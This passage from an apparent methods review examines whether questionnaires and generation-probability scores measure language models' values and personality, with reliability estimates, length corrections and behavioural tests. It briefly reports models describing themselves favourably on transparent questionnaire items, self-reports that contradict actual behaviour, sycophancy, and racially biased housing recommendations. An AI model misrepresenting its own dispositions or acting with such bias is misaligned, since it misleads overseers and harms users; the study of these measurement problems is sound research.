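| Expected correlation if it is a subset and the items reflect no constructs at all | .71 | .48 |
| Observed correlation | .74 | .77 |

As the bottom two rows show, the PVQ correlation of .74 is not enough to establish that models' answers are related to values. If a model's answers to the forty portraits had nothing to do with values, a score from two items per value would still correlate at .71 with a score from the same two items and two others, only slightly below the observed .74. The item structure of the PVQ-40 does show that most models' answers are related to values.

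It isn't surprising that the observed correlations are below the figures for full overlap. Song and colleagues gave slightly different instructions for the long and short forms, so a model may answer the same portrait differently in each. They also used ranks, while the calculation is for ordinary correlations. The overlap is less of a problem for personality, where the expected correlation would be .76 even without shared items. For values, a fair reference point could be as low as .65. The gap between .65 and .31 is still large, but smaller than the published one.

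### The value ranking depends on the scoring rule

Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with the mean log-probability per token instead of the sum. The average correlation with the PVQ-40 fell from .31 to −.04, and with the PVQ-21 from .28 to −.16. All sixteen correlations fell, as the table of models shows. The gap between the methods is therefore wider with per-token means and remains statistically significant (*p* = .004 for values and .012 for personality).

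The personality averages changed little, from .26 to .17 for the BFI-44 and from .11 to .14 for the BFI-10, because large changes in individual models went in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out. On the BFI-44, GPT-OSS 120B fell from .20 to −.50 and Qwen 3 235B from .90 to .40, while Qwen 2.5 7B rose from .41 to .82.

Song and colleagues also measured agreement with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. A perfect match scores 1, but with their formula a random order scores .59 on average for ten values and .74 for five traits. Compared with the PVQ-40, the summed scores reach .81, well above chance, and the per-token means reach .55, slightly below it. For personality, the summed scores reach .76 and the per-token means .75, both about chance level.

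The two methods therefore agree on a model's top values only if the log-probabilities are summed. One possible explanation is that the benevolence and universalism replies were shorter than the others. Another is that the per-token mean overcorrects for length or favours long sentences and stock phrases. The published results don't show which is right. Song and colleagues give correlations for the per-token means but not the ten value scores behind them, so it is also unclear which values replace benevolence at the top.

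Smaller decisions matter too. A plain average over all the replies gives a similar ranking to the two-step average, and the two versions have a mean correlation of .92. But switching between them changes the correlation with the PVQ-40 by .31 for Qwen 3 30B and by .22 for GPT-OSS 20B.

The questionnaire score also depends on whether researchers take it from the model's written answers or from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. Song and colleagues used option probabilities to compare base and instruction-tuned models. Switching from written answers to probabilities hardly changed the agreement between the two methods for three of the four instruction-tuned models, but it raised the correlation for Qwen 3 30B from −.08 to .55. This is probably because Qwen's written answers give five values the maximum score of 6.00, whereas probabilities can separate them. Since the correlation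 can change this much when the model hasn't changed, it is poor evidence about the model's values.

### Why benevolence comes first in seven of eight models

Benevolence ranks first in seven of the eight models. This agreement is unlikely to be chance, but it is not enough to show that the summed scores are reliable.

But the models' results are not independent, because every model scored the same replies, and the benevolence replies come from only 11 scenarios. If those replies happen to be short or conventionally worded, benevolence will score higher in every model. Adding more models would not reveal the problem, because they would score the same replies.

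If the ranking is reliable, benevolence should still come first with 11 different scenarios. The spread of the existing scores gives some indication of whether it would. Song and colleagues standardized each model's scores to a variance of about 1 across all values, then calculated the variance within each value. If benevolence replies shared a feature that raised their scores, those scores should cluster, with a variance well below 1. The variance for benevolence is above 1 in seven of the eight models, reaching 1.32 in Qwen 2.5 72B. The exception is GPT-OSS 120B (.52), the only model that does not rank benevolence first.

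### How reliable are the generation-probability scores?

The same pattern holds for the other values. On average across the models, the value tags explain 3.8% of the variance in the generation-probability scores (η² = .038), while random tags would explain 4.0%. Song and colleagues shuffled the tags 1,000 times for each model, and no model's η² was significantly higher than the shuffled results. The lowest *p*-value was .079, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The median was .60 for the values and .73 for the personality traits.

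These figures can be converted into an approximate reliability for each model's profile, which Song and colleagues did not calculate. The conversion is the same as for the PVQ-40, but with *N* = 226 instead of 40. Here *N* is the number of scenario-value pairs with at least one matching reply, across all ten values.

| Model | PVQ-40: η² | PVQ-40: reliability | Generation probability: η² | Generation probability: *F* | Generation probability: reliability |
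|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .715 | .88 | .070 | 1.81 | .45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .598 | .80 | .035 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .580 | .78 | .049 | 1.24 | .19 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .339 | .42 | .040 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .669 | .85 | .020 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .601 | .80 | .029 | 0.72 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .510 | .71 | .029 | 0.72 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .200 | 0 | .032 | 0.79 | 0 |

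Six of the eight models have an estimated reliability of zero. Qwen 2.5 72B has the highest estimate, .45, but this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0 to about .8, and the average *F* over the eight models is about .95, slightly below what would be expected if the tags made no difference. Even if .45 is right for the whole profile, reliability differs widely between values. The same calculation gives about .25 for self-direction, which has 9 scenarios, and .62 for power, which has 45.

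For Qwen 2.5 72B, the value scores and η² together imply that a single scenario's score for a value typically lies about 41 log-probability units from that value's mean. The standard error of the mean is therefore about 12 units for benevolence and 6 for power. Conformity, security and stimulation rank 4 to 6 and are within 4 units of each other, so their order is arbitrary. Benevolence is 36 units above power, or about 2.6 standard errors of the difference. This is stronger evidence of a real difference, but the pair was picked from 45 because it looked interesting, and this model has the clearest results.

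The reliability estimates are probably somewhat too low. The conversion assumes that the 226 scores are independent, but they come from at most 104 scenarios, and one reply can carry several tags. A scenario that makes all its replies improbable therefore lowers the scores of several values at once. These shared effects partly cancel in comparisons between values, but the conversion counts them fully as error. Subtracting each scenario's average would remove them and might reveal some structure, so an estimate of zero does not prove that a model's profile is pure noise.

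A split-half test by scenario would be a more direct check, but the paper and its appendices don't report one for these scores. One appendix splits the human raters in half twenty times, but not the scenarios. Anyone with the log-probabilities of the individual replies could run the test without querying a model again.

### Low agreement or a noisy measure?

Measurement error limits how high a correlation we can expect. The table below uses a PVQ-40 reliability of .73 and shows how to interpret the observed average correlation of .31 at different reliabilities of the generation-probability score.

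| Reliability of the generation-probability score | Highest correlation to expect | True correlation implied by an observed .31 |
|---|---|---|
| .73 | .73 | .42 |
| .45 | .57 | .54 |
| .19 | .37 | .83 |
| .13 | .31 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | Cannot be estimated |

The correlation of .31 between the two methods can't show that questionnaires misdescribe what models write. If the generation-probability score has a reliability of .13, the correlation would be this low even if the questionnaires described the models' writing perfectly, and most estimates of its reliability are below .13. If the score were as reliable as the questionnaire, the same correlation would be good evidence that the two methods measure largely different things.

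The observed average is higher than the reliability estimates allow. The expected maximum, calculated from each model's own two reliabilities, is .63 for Qwen 2.5 72B, .39 for Qwen 3 235B and 0 for the other six, for an average of .13. The reliabilities may be underestimated, or the errors in the two measures may be related. If some feature of the replies favours benevolence in every model, the two measures will match for every model that also scores high on benevolence in the questionnaire, and the average will count one coincidence as eight separate agreements. The generic agreement of .23 between different models and the fall to −.04 with per-token means both fit this explanation.

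The missing item structure is ambiguous for the same reason. Song and colleagues take it as evidence against stable dispositions, since a model that really favoured benevolence should assign high probabilities to benevolence replies in general. But η² compares the differences between values with the variation among replies, which is very large because the replies differ in wording, topic and length. Suppose Qwen 2.5 72B had preferences that shifted its value scores by a standard deviation of 5 units. A shift of 5 units makes a reply about 150 times as probable, but the reliability of the profile would still be only about .24, so the measure could easily miss preferences of that size.

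### Could the replies have shown value structure?

Song and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tested whether the replies can show any structure. Using the human ratings collected when Value Portrait was built, they divided the raters in half, worked out the value tags from one half, and calculated η² for the other half's average ratings of the same replies. They then swapped the halves' roles and repeated the calculation, doing this for twenty different splits.

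| Scores for the replies | η² for values | η² for personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected with no structure | .023 | .018 |
| Average ratings by people | .084 | .032 |
| Language models, summed log-probability | .022 | .015 |
| Language models, per-token mean | .021 | .014 |

The ratings do show value structure (*p* ≤ .004 in both directions of the first split, which Song and colleagues had designated in advance for the test). Replies tagged with the same value were similarly popular with people who had played no part in the tagging, so the value tags must carry some meaning. If the expected .023 comes from the usual formula, there were about 390 scenario–value pairs, and .084 corresponds to a reliability of about .74. The personality result was not significant, so it does not establish that the trait tags are meaningful.

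This control rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the replies and tags are too poor to measure anything, but it doesn't show that log-probabilities can measure values. People rated each reply on a six-point scale, and each average combines ratings from about 20 people. A long or oddly worded reply can still get a 5 from someone who agrees with it, whereas its log-probability drops with every unexpected word. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not matched to a model's probability of writing a reply, and present them as a check on sensitivity rather than a benchmark for the models.

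People's values are also only weakly related to their ratings. Across 24,320 ratings, people preferred replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, but the partial correlation was only .060, which explains less than half a percent of the remaining variation. With this many ratings, the effect is clearly not due to chance, but a single model gives only one log-probability per reply, which is far less data for detecting such a small effect.

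The per-token result, .021, is evidence against a narrower version of the objection, that differences in length hid the value structure. If they had, dividing by length should have recovered some of it, and it did not. But the per-token mean removes the effect of length only imperfectly, and it leaves all the variation from wording and topic.

### Would the models write anything like these replies?

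A log-probability is weak evidence of a model's tendencies if the model would never write anything similar. In Song and colleagues' sampling check, the best fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15 and a mean rank of 5.7. The mean would be about 2.7 if the fixed replies were indistinguishable from the model's own answers.

The averages conceal two very different groups of models:

| Model | Median rank of the best fixed reply | Mean rank |
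|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 | 9.6 |

A rank of 11 is the worst possible. It means that all ten of the model's own answers were more probable than any of the fixed replies, which happened in at least half the scenarios for both Gemma models. Song and colleagues suggest that the top four models' own answers are more varied than the curated replies, which would make each answer less probable. Longer answers would also be less probable.

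The check makes it less likely that unnatural replies explain the missing structure. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores have the most structure even though its fixed replies rank poorly, while GPT-OSS 120B's scores have no detectable structure even though its fixed replies nearly always rank first, so whatever hides the structure affects both groups.

### Evidence that the disagreement is not only noise

When Song and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to hide the constructs they measure, agreement with the generation probabilities rose from .31 to .42 for the PVQ-40 and from .26 to .46 for the BFI-44. This rise is hard to explain by noise in the generation probabilities, which were the same in both comparisons. The rewritten questionnaires were also less reliable, so noise alone should have lowered agreement. A rise is expected under Song and colleagues' explanation, because models that can't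 easily tell what an item measures have less opportunity to give the answer that suits an assistant. However, they report no significance test for the rise, and some of the correlations for single models move by more than this when only the scoring rule changes.

The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models gives less support to the idea that tuning teaches models to describe themselves more favourably than they write. If it did, agreement between the methods should fall after tuning. Average agreement on personality did fall, from .53 to .28, although two of the four pairs did not change. Average agreement on values hardly changed, from .32 to .34, because it rose in two pairs and fell in the other two. For example, it fell from .67 to .21 for Gemma 3 27B but rose from −.32 to .13 for Gemma 3 4B.

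### How the claims changed

Song and colleagues have become more cautious over successive versions of their paper. In an earlier version, titled *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, they called generation-based profiling "a more reliable approach to LLM psychometrics" and suggested that stable dispositions in language models may not exist. They also took the sampling check as confirmation that the fixed replies are likely responses. In the later version, they replaced "Psychology" in the title with "Behavior" and wrote in the appendix that the sampling comparisons "do not establish how often the exact candidates would appear" when a model writes freely, and that the human control covers only values.

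The earlier phrase "more reliable" is the hardest to defend. In the psychometric sense, the PVQ-40 is the more reliable measure in seven of the eight models, and in the eighth both estimates are zero. Transparent wording may have inflated the questionnaire's figures, but that concerns its validity and doesn't make the generation-probability scores more reliable. The generation-probability method is worth developing further because it avoids asking a model to describe itself. At the measure's present length and with its present scoring, however, the scores are too noisy to use as the standard for judging a questionnaire.

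## Do the scores carry over to longer answers and to behaviour?

Most users get answers of a paragraph or more that the model writes itself, whereas a questionnaire asks for one phrase at a time and a generation-probability score is based on replies the model didn't write. Reply length is a nuisance variable in a log-probability score, but when the model writes its own answer, length is also part of its behaviour. If a model's advice favours security when a user wants two sentences and self-direction when a user wants two pages, no single value profile describes the model.

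### Short choices and long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values in short and long answers from five families of small models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B. They tested each model before and after alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

The short answers came from DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each. The dataset lists the values behind each action, but the model receives only the dilemma and picks an action. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. Honesty, courage and four other values support telling people, while self, independence and privacy support keeping quiet.

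To turn the choices into scores, Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players of team games from match results. Each value is a player, each list of values is a team, and the action the model picks is the winner. The algorithm describes a value *a* by a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the strength of a team *A* is a sum over its members:

$$\eta(A) = \sum_{a \in A} p'_a, \qquad p'_a \sim N(p_a, \beta^2), \qquad p_a \sim N(\mu_a, \sigma_a^2)$$

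After each choice, the algorithm raises the means on the winning side, lowers those on the losing side and reduces the uncertainty around all of them. Each value's final mean is its score. The Qwen model, for example, scored 32.31 for respect, 29.05 for trust and 20.28 for avoiding conflict.

For the long answers, the models were told to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, beginning with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o split each answer into arguments and labelled them with values from the dataset's list of 301. A value's score for each answer depends on how early it first appears. For example, a value that first appears in the second of ten arguments gets −0.2. Its final score is the average over all answers.

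The two sets of scores correlated only weakly in every model family. Alignment improved the match a little, least clearly for Mistral and OLMo. Scores from the long answers didn't agree well with each other either. Scores from five arguments differed most from the rest, while scores from 10 and 20 arguments were closer together, especially on the dilemmas. Nair and Wang also used 63 survey questions on subjects such as crime and automation. Agreement between the long formats was generally lower on these questions, and alignment did not reliably improve it.

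Some of this disagreement probably comes from the scoring. A value that turns up in several arguments has more chances to appear early. If a value occurs in *m* of *k* arguments in random order, its first appearance is at position (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1) on average. In an answer with 20 arguments, a value that occurs once therefore scores about −.53 and a value that occurs four times scores −.21, even though the order is random. The short-answer score is affected by list length. TrueSkill adds up the skills of a team's members, so it predicts that Emma's list of six values will beat the list of three, as long as typical means are positive. If a model picks the shorter list, the result contradicts that prediction, and the algorithm raises those three values sharply.

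The long-answer task is also partly another form of self-report, because it tells the model to rank its arguments by its own preferences, which a user asking for advice on a dilemma wouldn't usually do. The study shows that the format of an answer changes the value profile, which is a problem for generalising from short answers. It doesn't show which of the profiles, if any, matches the model's normal advice.

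### Longer answers have room for more values

Many researchers use people or another model to label the values in free text and then count the labels. Longer answers raise these counts, so a model can seem to care more about a value when it has only written more. If a model expresses benevolence in 5% of its sentences and tradition in 1%, then 40% of its ten-sentence answers will express benevolence at least once and 10% will express tradition. For thirty-sentence answers, the figures are 79% and 26%.

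Dividing the count by the number of sentences is the obvious correction, but it assumes that values keep appearing at the same rate. If a model makes its main points early and then adds detail, the division penalises long answers too much. A regression can estimate the actual effect of length. For a response with score *S* and length *L*,

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S - \beta\,(L - L_0)$$

where *β* is the average gain from one more character and *L*₀ is a reference length at which the score stays the same.

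Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, give a worked example. Their benchmark measures medical reasoning rather than values, but it has the same problem, since a long response has more opportunities to meet the points on a physician's checklist. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave two models the same 406 clinical cases with three instructions, asking for a concise, a standard or a detailed interpretation. One model's median response grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and the other's from about 820 to 2,500.
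2. For each model and each of two types of case, they fitted a line through the three average scores. The four slopes were .079, .042, .052 and .057 per 1,000 characters, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. They averaged the slopes to get a *β* of .058 per 1,000 characters.
4. They set *L*₀ to the median length of ten models' standard responses, which was 1,151 characters for one type of case and 1,730 for the other.
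5. They adjusted every response, with a minimum score of 0. Responses with a dangerous error stayed at 0.

With a reference length of 1,730 characters, the length adjustment lowers a 2,730-character response's score from .40 to .34 and raises a 730-character response's score from .30 to .36. In the benchmark, the adjustment left the order of the ten models unchanged for one type of case and changed it slightly for the other (a rank correlation of .93). In the second type, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from .453 to .407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3.

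Varying the length of one model's answers is better than comparing wordy models with terse ones, because those models may differ in many other ways. But an instruction to be detailed also changes what a model writes about, so the slope mixes the effects of length and content. Zhao and colleagues also applied a slope from two models to all ten, and they describe the result as a sensitivity analysis that does not remove the influence of length.

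A researcher who borrows the method for values needs a separate slope for each value, because extra sentences might add many warnings, which express security, but hardly any appeals to tradition. Reporting the unadjusted score also makes sense, because a user who reads a long answer is exposed to everything in it. The adjusted score is more useful for comparing what two models emphasise.

### Repetition, persuasion and free text

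A value profile can't carry over to new situations if the model's answers change when the same question is repeated. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models every question ten times. They used the PVQ-40 and 1,613 scenarios in which the model chooses between two conflicting values and between two actions. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once.

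| Model | PVQ-40 | Scenarios: value | Scenarios: action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 34.1% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The flip rate is a strict measure. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will change its answer at least once in ten attempts on 65% of questions. The PVQ-40 also has six options instead of two, and a change from "like me" to "somewhat like me" counts as much as a change from one end of the scale to the other. The PVQ-40 column therefore exaggerates how much a value score would move.

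Giving the same answers to a repeated prompt isn't enough to show that a model's answers are reliable. Mistral-7B never changed a PVQ-40 answer when the prompt stayed the same, but after small changes to the prompt, only 20.5% of its answers matched the original ones. Picking one of the six options at random would give about 17%. In the scenarios, Llama-3-8B tended to choose the second option. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two options, it kept the same value in only 33% of cases.

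Du and colleagues then had a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's answer for nine rounds. Because both sides were the same model, the persuader was no more capable than its target. The results tended towards extremes, with some models keeping their judgment through every round. A score from a single question may no longer apply in long conversations, where users often push back.

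In a third task, each model wrote ten free-text opinions on every question. The researchers measured how often all ten took the same side, and used a sentence encoder to measure how similar the texts were. The first measure is more useful, because texts that argue for opposite actions can still share a topic and most of their vocabulary. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 1. These ratings did not consistently match the models' actual stability, so asking a model how sure it is can't replace asking the question again in another form.

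### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Psychologists use the term "ecological validity" for how well a test result holds in realistic situations. Jung and colleagues checked the ecological validity of three questionnaires by pairing them with tasks people might give a chatbot.

| Questionnaire | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write 48 reference letters, half for "Kelly" (female) and half for "Joseph" (male) | How far the letters use stereotypically male words for men and female words for women |
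| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to a white or a Black person moving to a large US city | Difference in the neighbourhoods' average income, employment and similar indicators |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of the advice that supports a moral foundation, such as care or authority |

The questionnaires passed some of the reliability checks. When the researchers reworded the items, most of the 17 models kept their answers about as often as a comparison group of 144 people. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt also made little difference. Reversing the answer options changed more answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

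The tests also correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. The correlation was .47 between sexism and racism, .43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need protection), and −.37 between fairness and hostile sexism. All three fall short of the roughly .48 that a correlation over 17 models needs to be significant at the usual two-sided 5% level.

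The questionnaires did not predict behaviour. Correlations between test scores and task scores ranged from weakly positive to strongly negative. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that appeared less sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to show more of that bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but often used words about warmth and kindness in its letters for women.

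Sampling noise in the task scores can't explain this. Jung and colleagues ran each task five times and published the means and standard deviations, which imply that noise makes up less than 1% of the variance between models for housing, about 17% for the letters and at most about a quarter for the moral advice.

However, the tasks may not measure what they are meant to measure very well. The word list for the letters counts "her" and "him" as stereotypically female words but leaves out "his". A letter that praises "her work" therefore gets a point that a letter praising "his work" does not, which raises every model's sexism score. In the housing task, bias grows with model size. The gap between recommendations for white and Black users is almost zero in Gemma 3 1B, and rises from 0.86 in Qwen 2.5 7B to 3.21 in Qwen 2.5 72B. A small model may contain too little information about American neighbourhoods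 to produce different recommendations for the two users. If larger models are also better at identifying acceptable questionnaire answers, size alone could produce the negative correlation.

These flaws make it hard to say how strongly the models' attitudes and behaviour are related. The questionnaires are still inadequate as a safety check, because a developer who relied on a low racism score would release a model that steers Black users to poorer neighbourhoods.

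### Questions about a chatbot's own habits

Such failures may occur because questionnaires written for people ask about things that don't apply to chatbots. Contreras tested this by asking 25 models about their own habits as chatbots and comparing their answers with how they replied to users' requests. Each model answered 20 ordinary requests five times, for 2,500 replies in total. The requests let the models be cautious, wordy or opinionated without telling them to. Three large models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

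| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Corrected for unreliability | Self-report with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 | .53 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 | .14 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 | −.11 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 | −.11 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 | .20 |

The average correlation with the human ratings is .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18). Guardedness is the most informative case, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed well with the judges' (.63). Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but raters placed it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but raters placed it slightly above average.

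Verbosity may be an exception, but the interval for its correlation runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (.12) and was more closely related to unrequested extras, such as offers of further help (.35).

The model judges' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for the human ratings, so the judges' verbosity ratings mostly reflected length. On responsiveness, the judges' ratings agreed with the models' self-descriptions much more than the human ratings did (.53 against .18), and controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the judges' agreement. The evidence for a difference between judges and people is a single test with *p* = .04 and no correction for multiple tests, so the difference may not replicate. If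 it does, a researcher who checks a questionnaire only against model judges could wrongly conclude that it works.

### Why a reliable score can predict nothing

The self-report scales in this comparison were highly reliable, so measurement error in the questionnaire can't explain the low correlations. To see how this is possible, divide the variance of a score into three shares. Let *w* be the share from a disposition that also affects behaviour, *h* the share from something stable that doesn't affect it (such as a habit of choosing high numbers) and *e* the share from error. The shares add up to 1. Then

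$$\text{reliability} = w + h, \qquad \text{highest possible correlation with behaviour} = \sqrt{w}$$

Reliability sets a ceiling on the correlation because *w* can't be larger than *w* + *h*, but it puts no lower limit on *w*.

| | *w* | *h* | *e* | Reliability | Highest correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire | .04 | .90 | .06 | .94 | .20 |
| Noisy but relevant measure | .30 | 0 | .70 | .30 | .55 |

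In this invented example, the less reliable measure could be the better predictor. Adding items would help it but would hardly help the questionnaire. Removing all of the questionnaire's error would raise its highest possible correlation only from .20 to .21, because nearly all of the remaining variance would come from the answer habit.

Real questionnaires may resemble the first row. The generation-probability scores have the large error of the second row, but nobody knows whether they also have the same *w* as that row.

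### What happens when the model plays a person?

Researchers can try to change a model's values and see whether both methods detect the change, instead of correlating scores across models. Song and colleagues told seven models to adopt personas, such as a woman or a right-wing person, and measured how far each value score moved from the model's normal profile. They used the cosine to compare these shifts with the value differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. A negative cosine means the two patterns are opposed.

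| Persona | PVQ-40 | Generation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Age 20–39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Age 80 or over | .89 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| No university education | .53 | −.40 |
| University education | .10 | .35 |
| Mean | .60 | −.03 |

On the PVQ-40, 62 of the 80 shifts went in the same direction as the human difference. With generation probabilities, 40 did, the number expected by chance. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can express the values of the people they play.

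The null result could be due to noise in the generation-probability scores, which is large enough to hide a real change in the model's priorities. The questionnaire result isn't entirely reassuring either, because the cosine doesn't measure the size of a shift. Relative to the spread of each profile, the PVQ-40 shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences (0.67 against 0.20), so the models may have been exaggerating familiar stereotypes.

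In three of the four pairs in the generation-probability column, the two cosines are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, which noise alone doesn't explain well. The human differences from the average are also opposite within each pair, because if men value power more than average, women must value it less. If every persona shifted the model's scores in the same way, that shift would therefore match one group in each pair and contradict the other, and the mean cosine would be close to zero. Reply length could cause such a shift if any persona instruction makes every token of the fixed replies slightly less probable.

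A researcher could subtract the female persona's scores from the male persona's to remove any shift common to both, then compare the difference with the gap between men and women in the survey. Until someone does this, the mean of −.03 is weak evidence that the models' writing doesn't reflect the persona.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts poorly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite research in which the correlation rarely exceeds about .20. An intention to do a specific thing predicts behaviour better, with a correlation of about .47. They argue that earlier studies may have found no link between language models' answers and behaviour because the researchers asked the wrong kind of question, and asked it in a separate conversation from the behaviour test.

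They therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, a person's intention to do something predicts whether they do it, and the intention depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. For example, a Big Five item is about whether the model is cautious in general, while the corresponding planned-behaviour item is about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this particular card game.

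Eleven models answered the questions and completed four tasks: a card game about risk and tests of sycophancy (whether they give in to a group's opinion), honesty (whether their stated confidence stays consistent) and implicit bias. The researchers tested each model under 54 conditions that varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, then calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour within each model. The table gives the results when the questions and the task were in the same conversation.

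| Task | Planned behaviour | Best Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .06 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | .07 |
| Risk | .22 | .06 |

The average correlation for planned behaviour was .25 over all four tasks and .40 without the implicit-bias task, where the correlation was −.59. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias in a given condition showed more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal, because something similar happens in people who try hard to suppress a bias, but anyone who took the self-report at face value would still have made the wrong prediction. Correlations also differed greatly between models, from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

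Most of the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. It survived for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy, where the behaviour varied from one conversation to the next. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't make their behaviour match. The researchers say that self-reports and behaviour can agree because a stable property of the model affects both, or because the model reads its earlier answers and continues in the same way. People don't ordinarily give a chatbot a questionnaire before using it, so only the stable property helps to predict what it will do.

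The human figure of .47 describes differences between people, while the .40 describes how one model's answers and behaviour vary together across settings, so comparing them needs some care. A model could score well on the second measure even if the questionnaire were useless for telling which of two models takes more risks. Specific questions also don't seem to be enough on their own. Contreras's items were specific to chatbots, but each was asked in a fresh conversation, and they hardly predicted differences between models.

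The argument about broad traits still matters for values, because the PVQ-40 asks about goals that apply in almost any situation. With 25 models, a true correlation of .20 would have a 95% interval from about −.21 to .55, so a single near-zero result doesn't rule it out. A fairer test would average many different acts. If one act correlates at *r* with the value score and the acts correlate at *q* with each other, the average of *n* acts correlates at

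$$r_n = r\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,q}}$$

With *r* = .20 and *q* = .10, an average over 20 acts would correlate with the score at .53. Averaging helps only if the acts are different. The 48 reference letters in the sexism study are all examples of one task, so averaging them measures letter-writing more precisely but doesn't measure sexism broadly. The 20 requests in Contreras's study were more varied, but the average correlation was still only .09.

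## What should a measure pass before its scores are trusted?

Every measure so far has passed some checks and failed others, so the verdict on it can depend on which checks a researcher reports. Researchers have less room to choose if they set the checks and the passing criteria before seeing any scores. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues did this for a large comparison of answer formats in *STONIC* (2026).

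### When can different formats share one profile?

The situations, 5,144 in all, came from four existing collections: Value Portrait (104), DailyDilemmas (1,360), MoralChoice (680 short moral dilemmas) and AIRiskDilemmas (3,000 conflicts over AI policy and use). Each has ready-made replies, five in Value Portrait and two elsewhere. The researchers tested 35 configurations of open models, 20 instruction-tuned and 15 base, in three formats:

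- **Rating:** the model sees one reply at a time and picks one of six phrases to say how far it endorses it.
- **Choice:** the model picks one of two replies and sees every pair in both orders.
- **Free answer:** the model sees no replies and writes its own.

The models also took the PVQ-40, which the researchers analysed separately because its portraits do not correspond to the situations.

A single profile averaged from the three formats might not match any of them. In one Value Portrait situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between replies, it picked a different one in all eight comparisons that included it. Its free answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

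Chetvergov and colleagues combine formats only if a result meets all of the following conditions. Each format must first give usable answers to at least 80% of the situations in every collection. An effect must then be significant after correction for the number of tests, have the same direction in at least three collections and keep that direction whichever collection they leave out. For value profiles, two formats must also agree better on the same situation than on randomly paired situations.

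| Finding | Configurations with enough data to calculate it | Configurations that met every condition | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings predict choices | 17 | 10 | The higher-rated reply wins about 73% of the time |
| Ratings and choices give the same value profile | 17 | 0 | Rank correlation .73 |
| Ratings and free answers give the same profile | 18 | 0 | .43 |
| Choices and free answers give the same profile | 23 | 0 | .50 |
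| The model prefers its own earlier answer to a ready-made reply | 24 | 17 | .79 on a scale from −1 to 1 |

The three zeros come from low coverage, so they do not show that the profiles disagree. A program had to find the values in each text, and it found none in almost half of the free answers. Ratings and free answers matched better than randomly paired situations in all 18 configurations, though only slightly.

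A different program would have solved the coverage problem. Three of the alternatives found values in 97% of the same answers, but they often disagreed about which value came first. One of them assigned several values to nearly every answer, with almost no gap between the top two. A coverage rule is therefore useful only if the labels are also checked against human judgment. Three annotators labelled 200 of the answers with moderate agreement (.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

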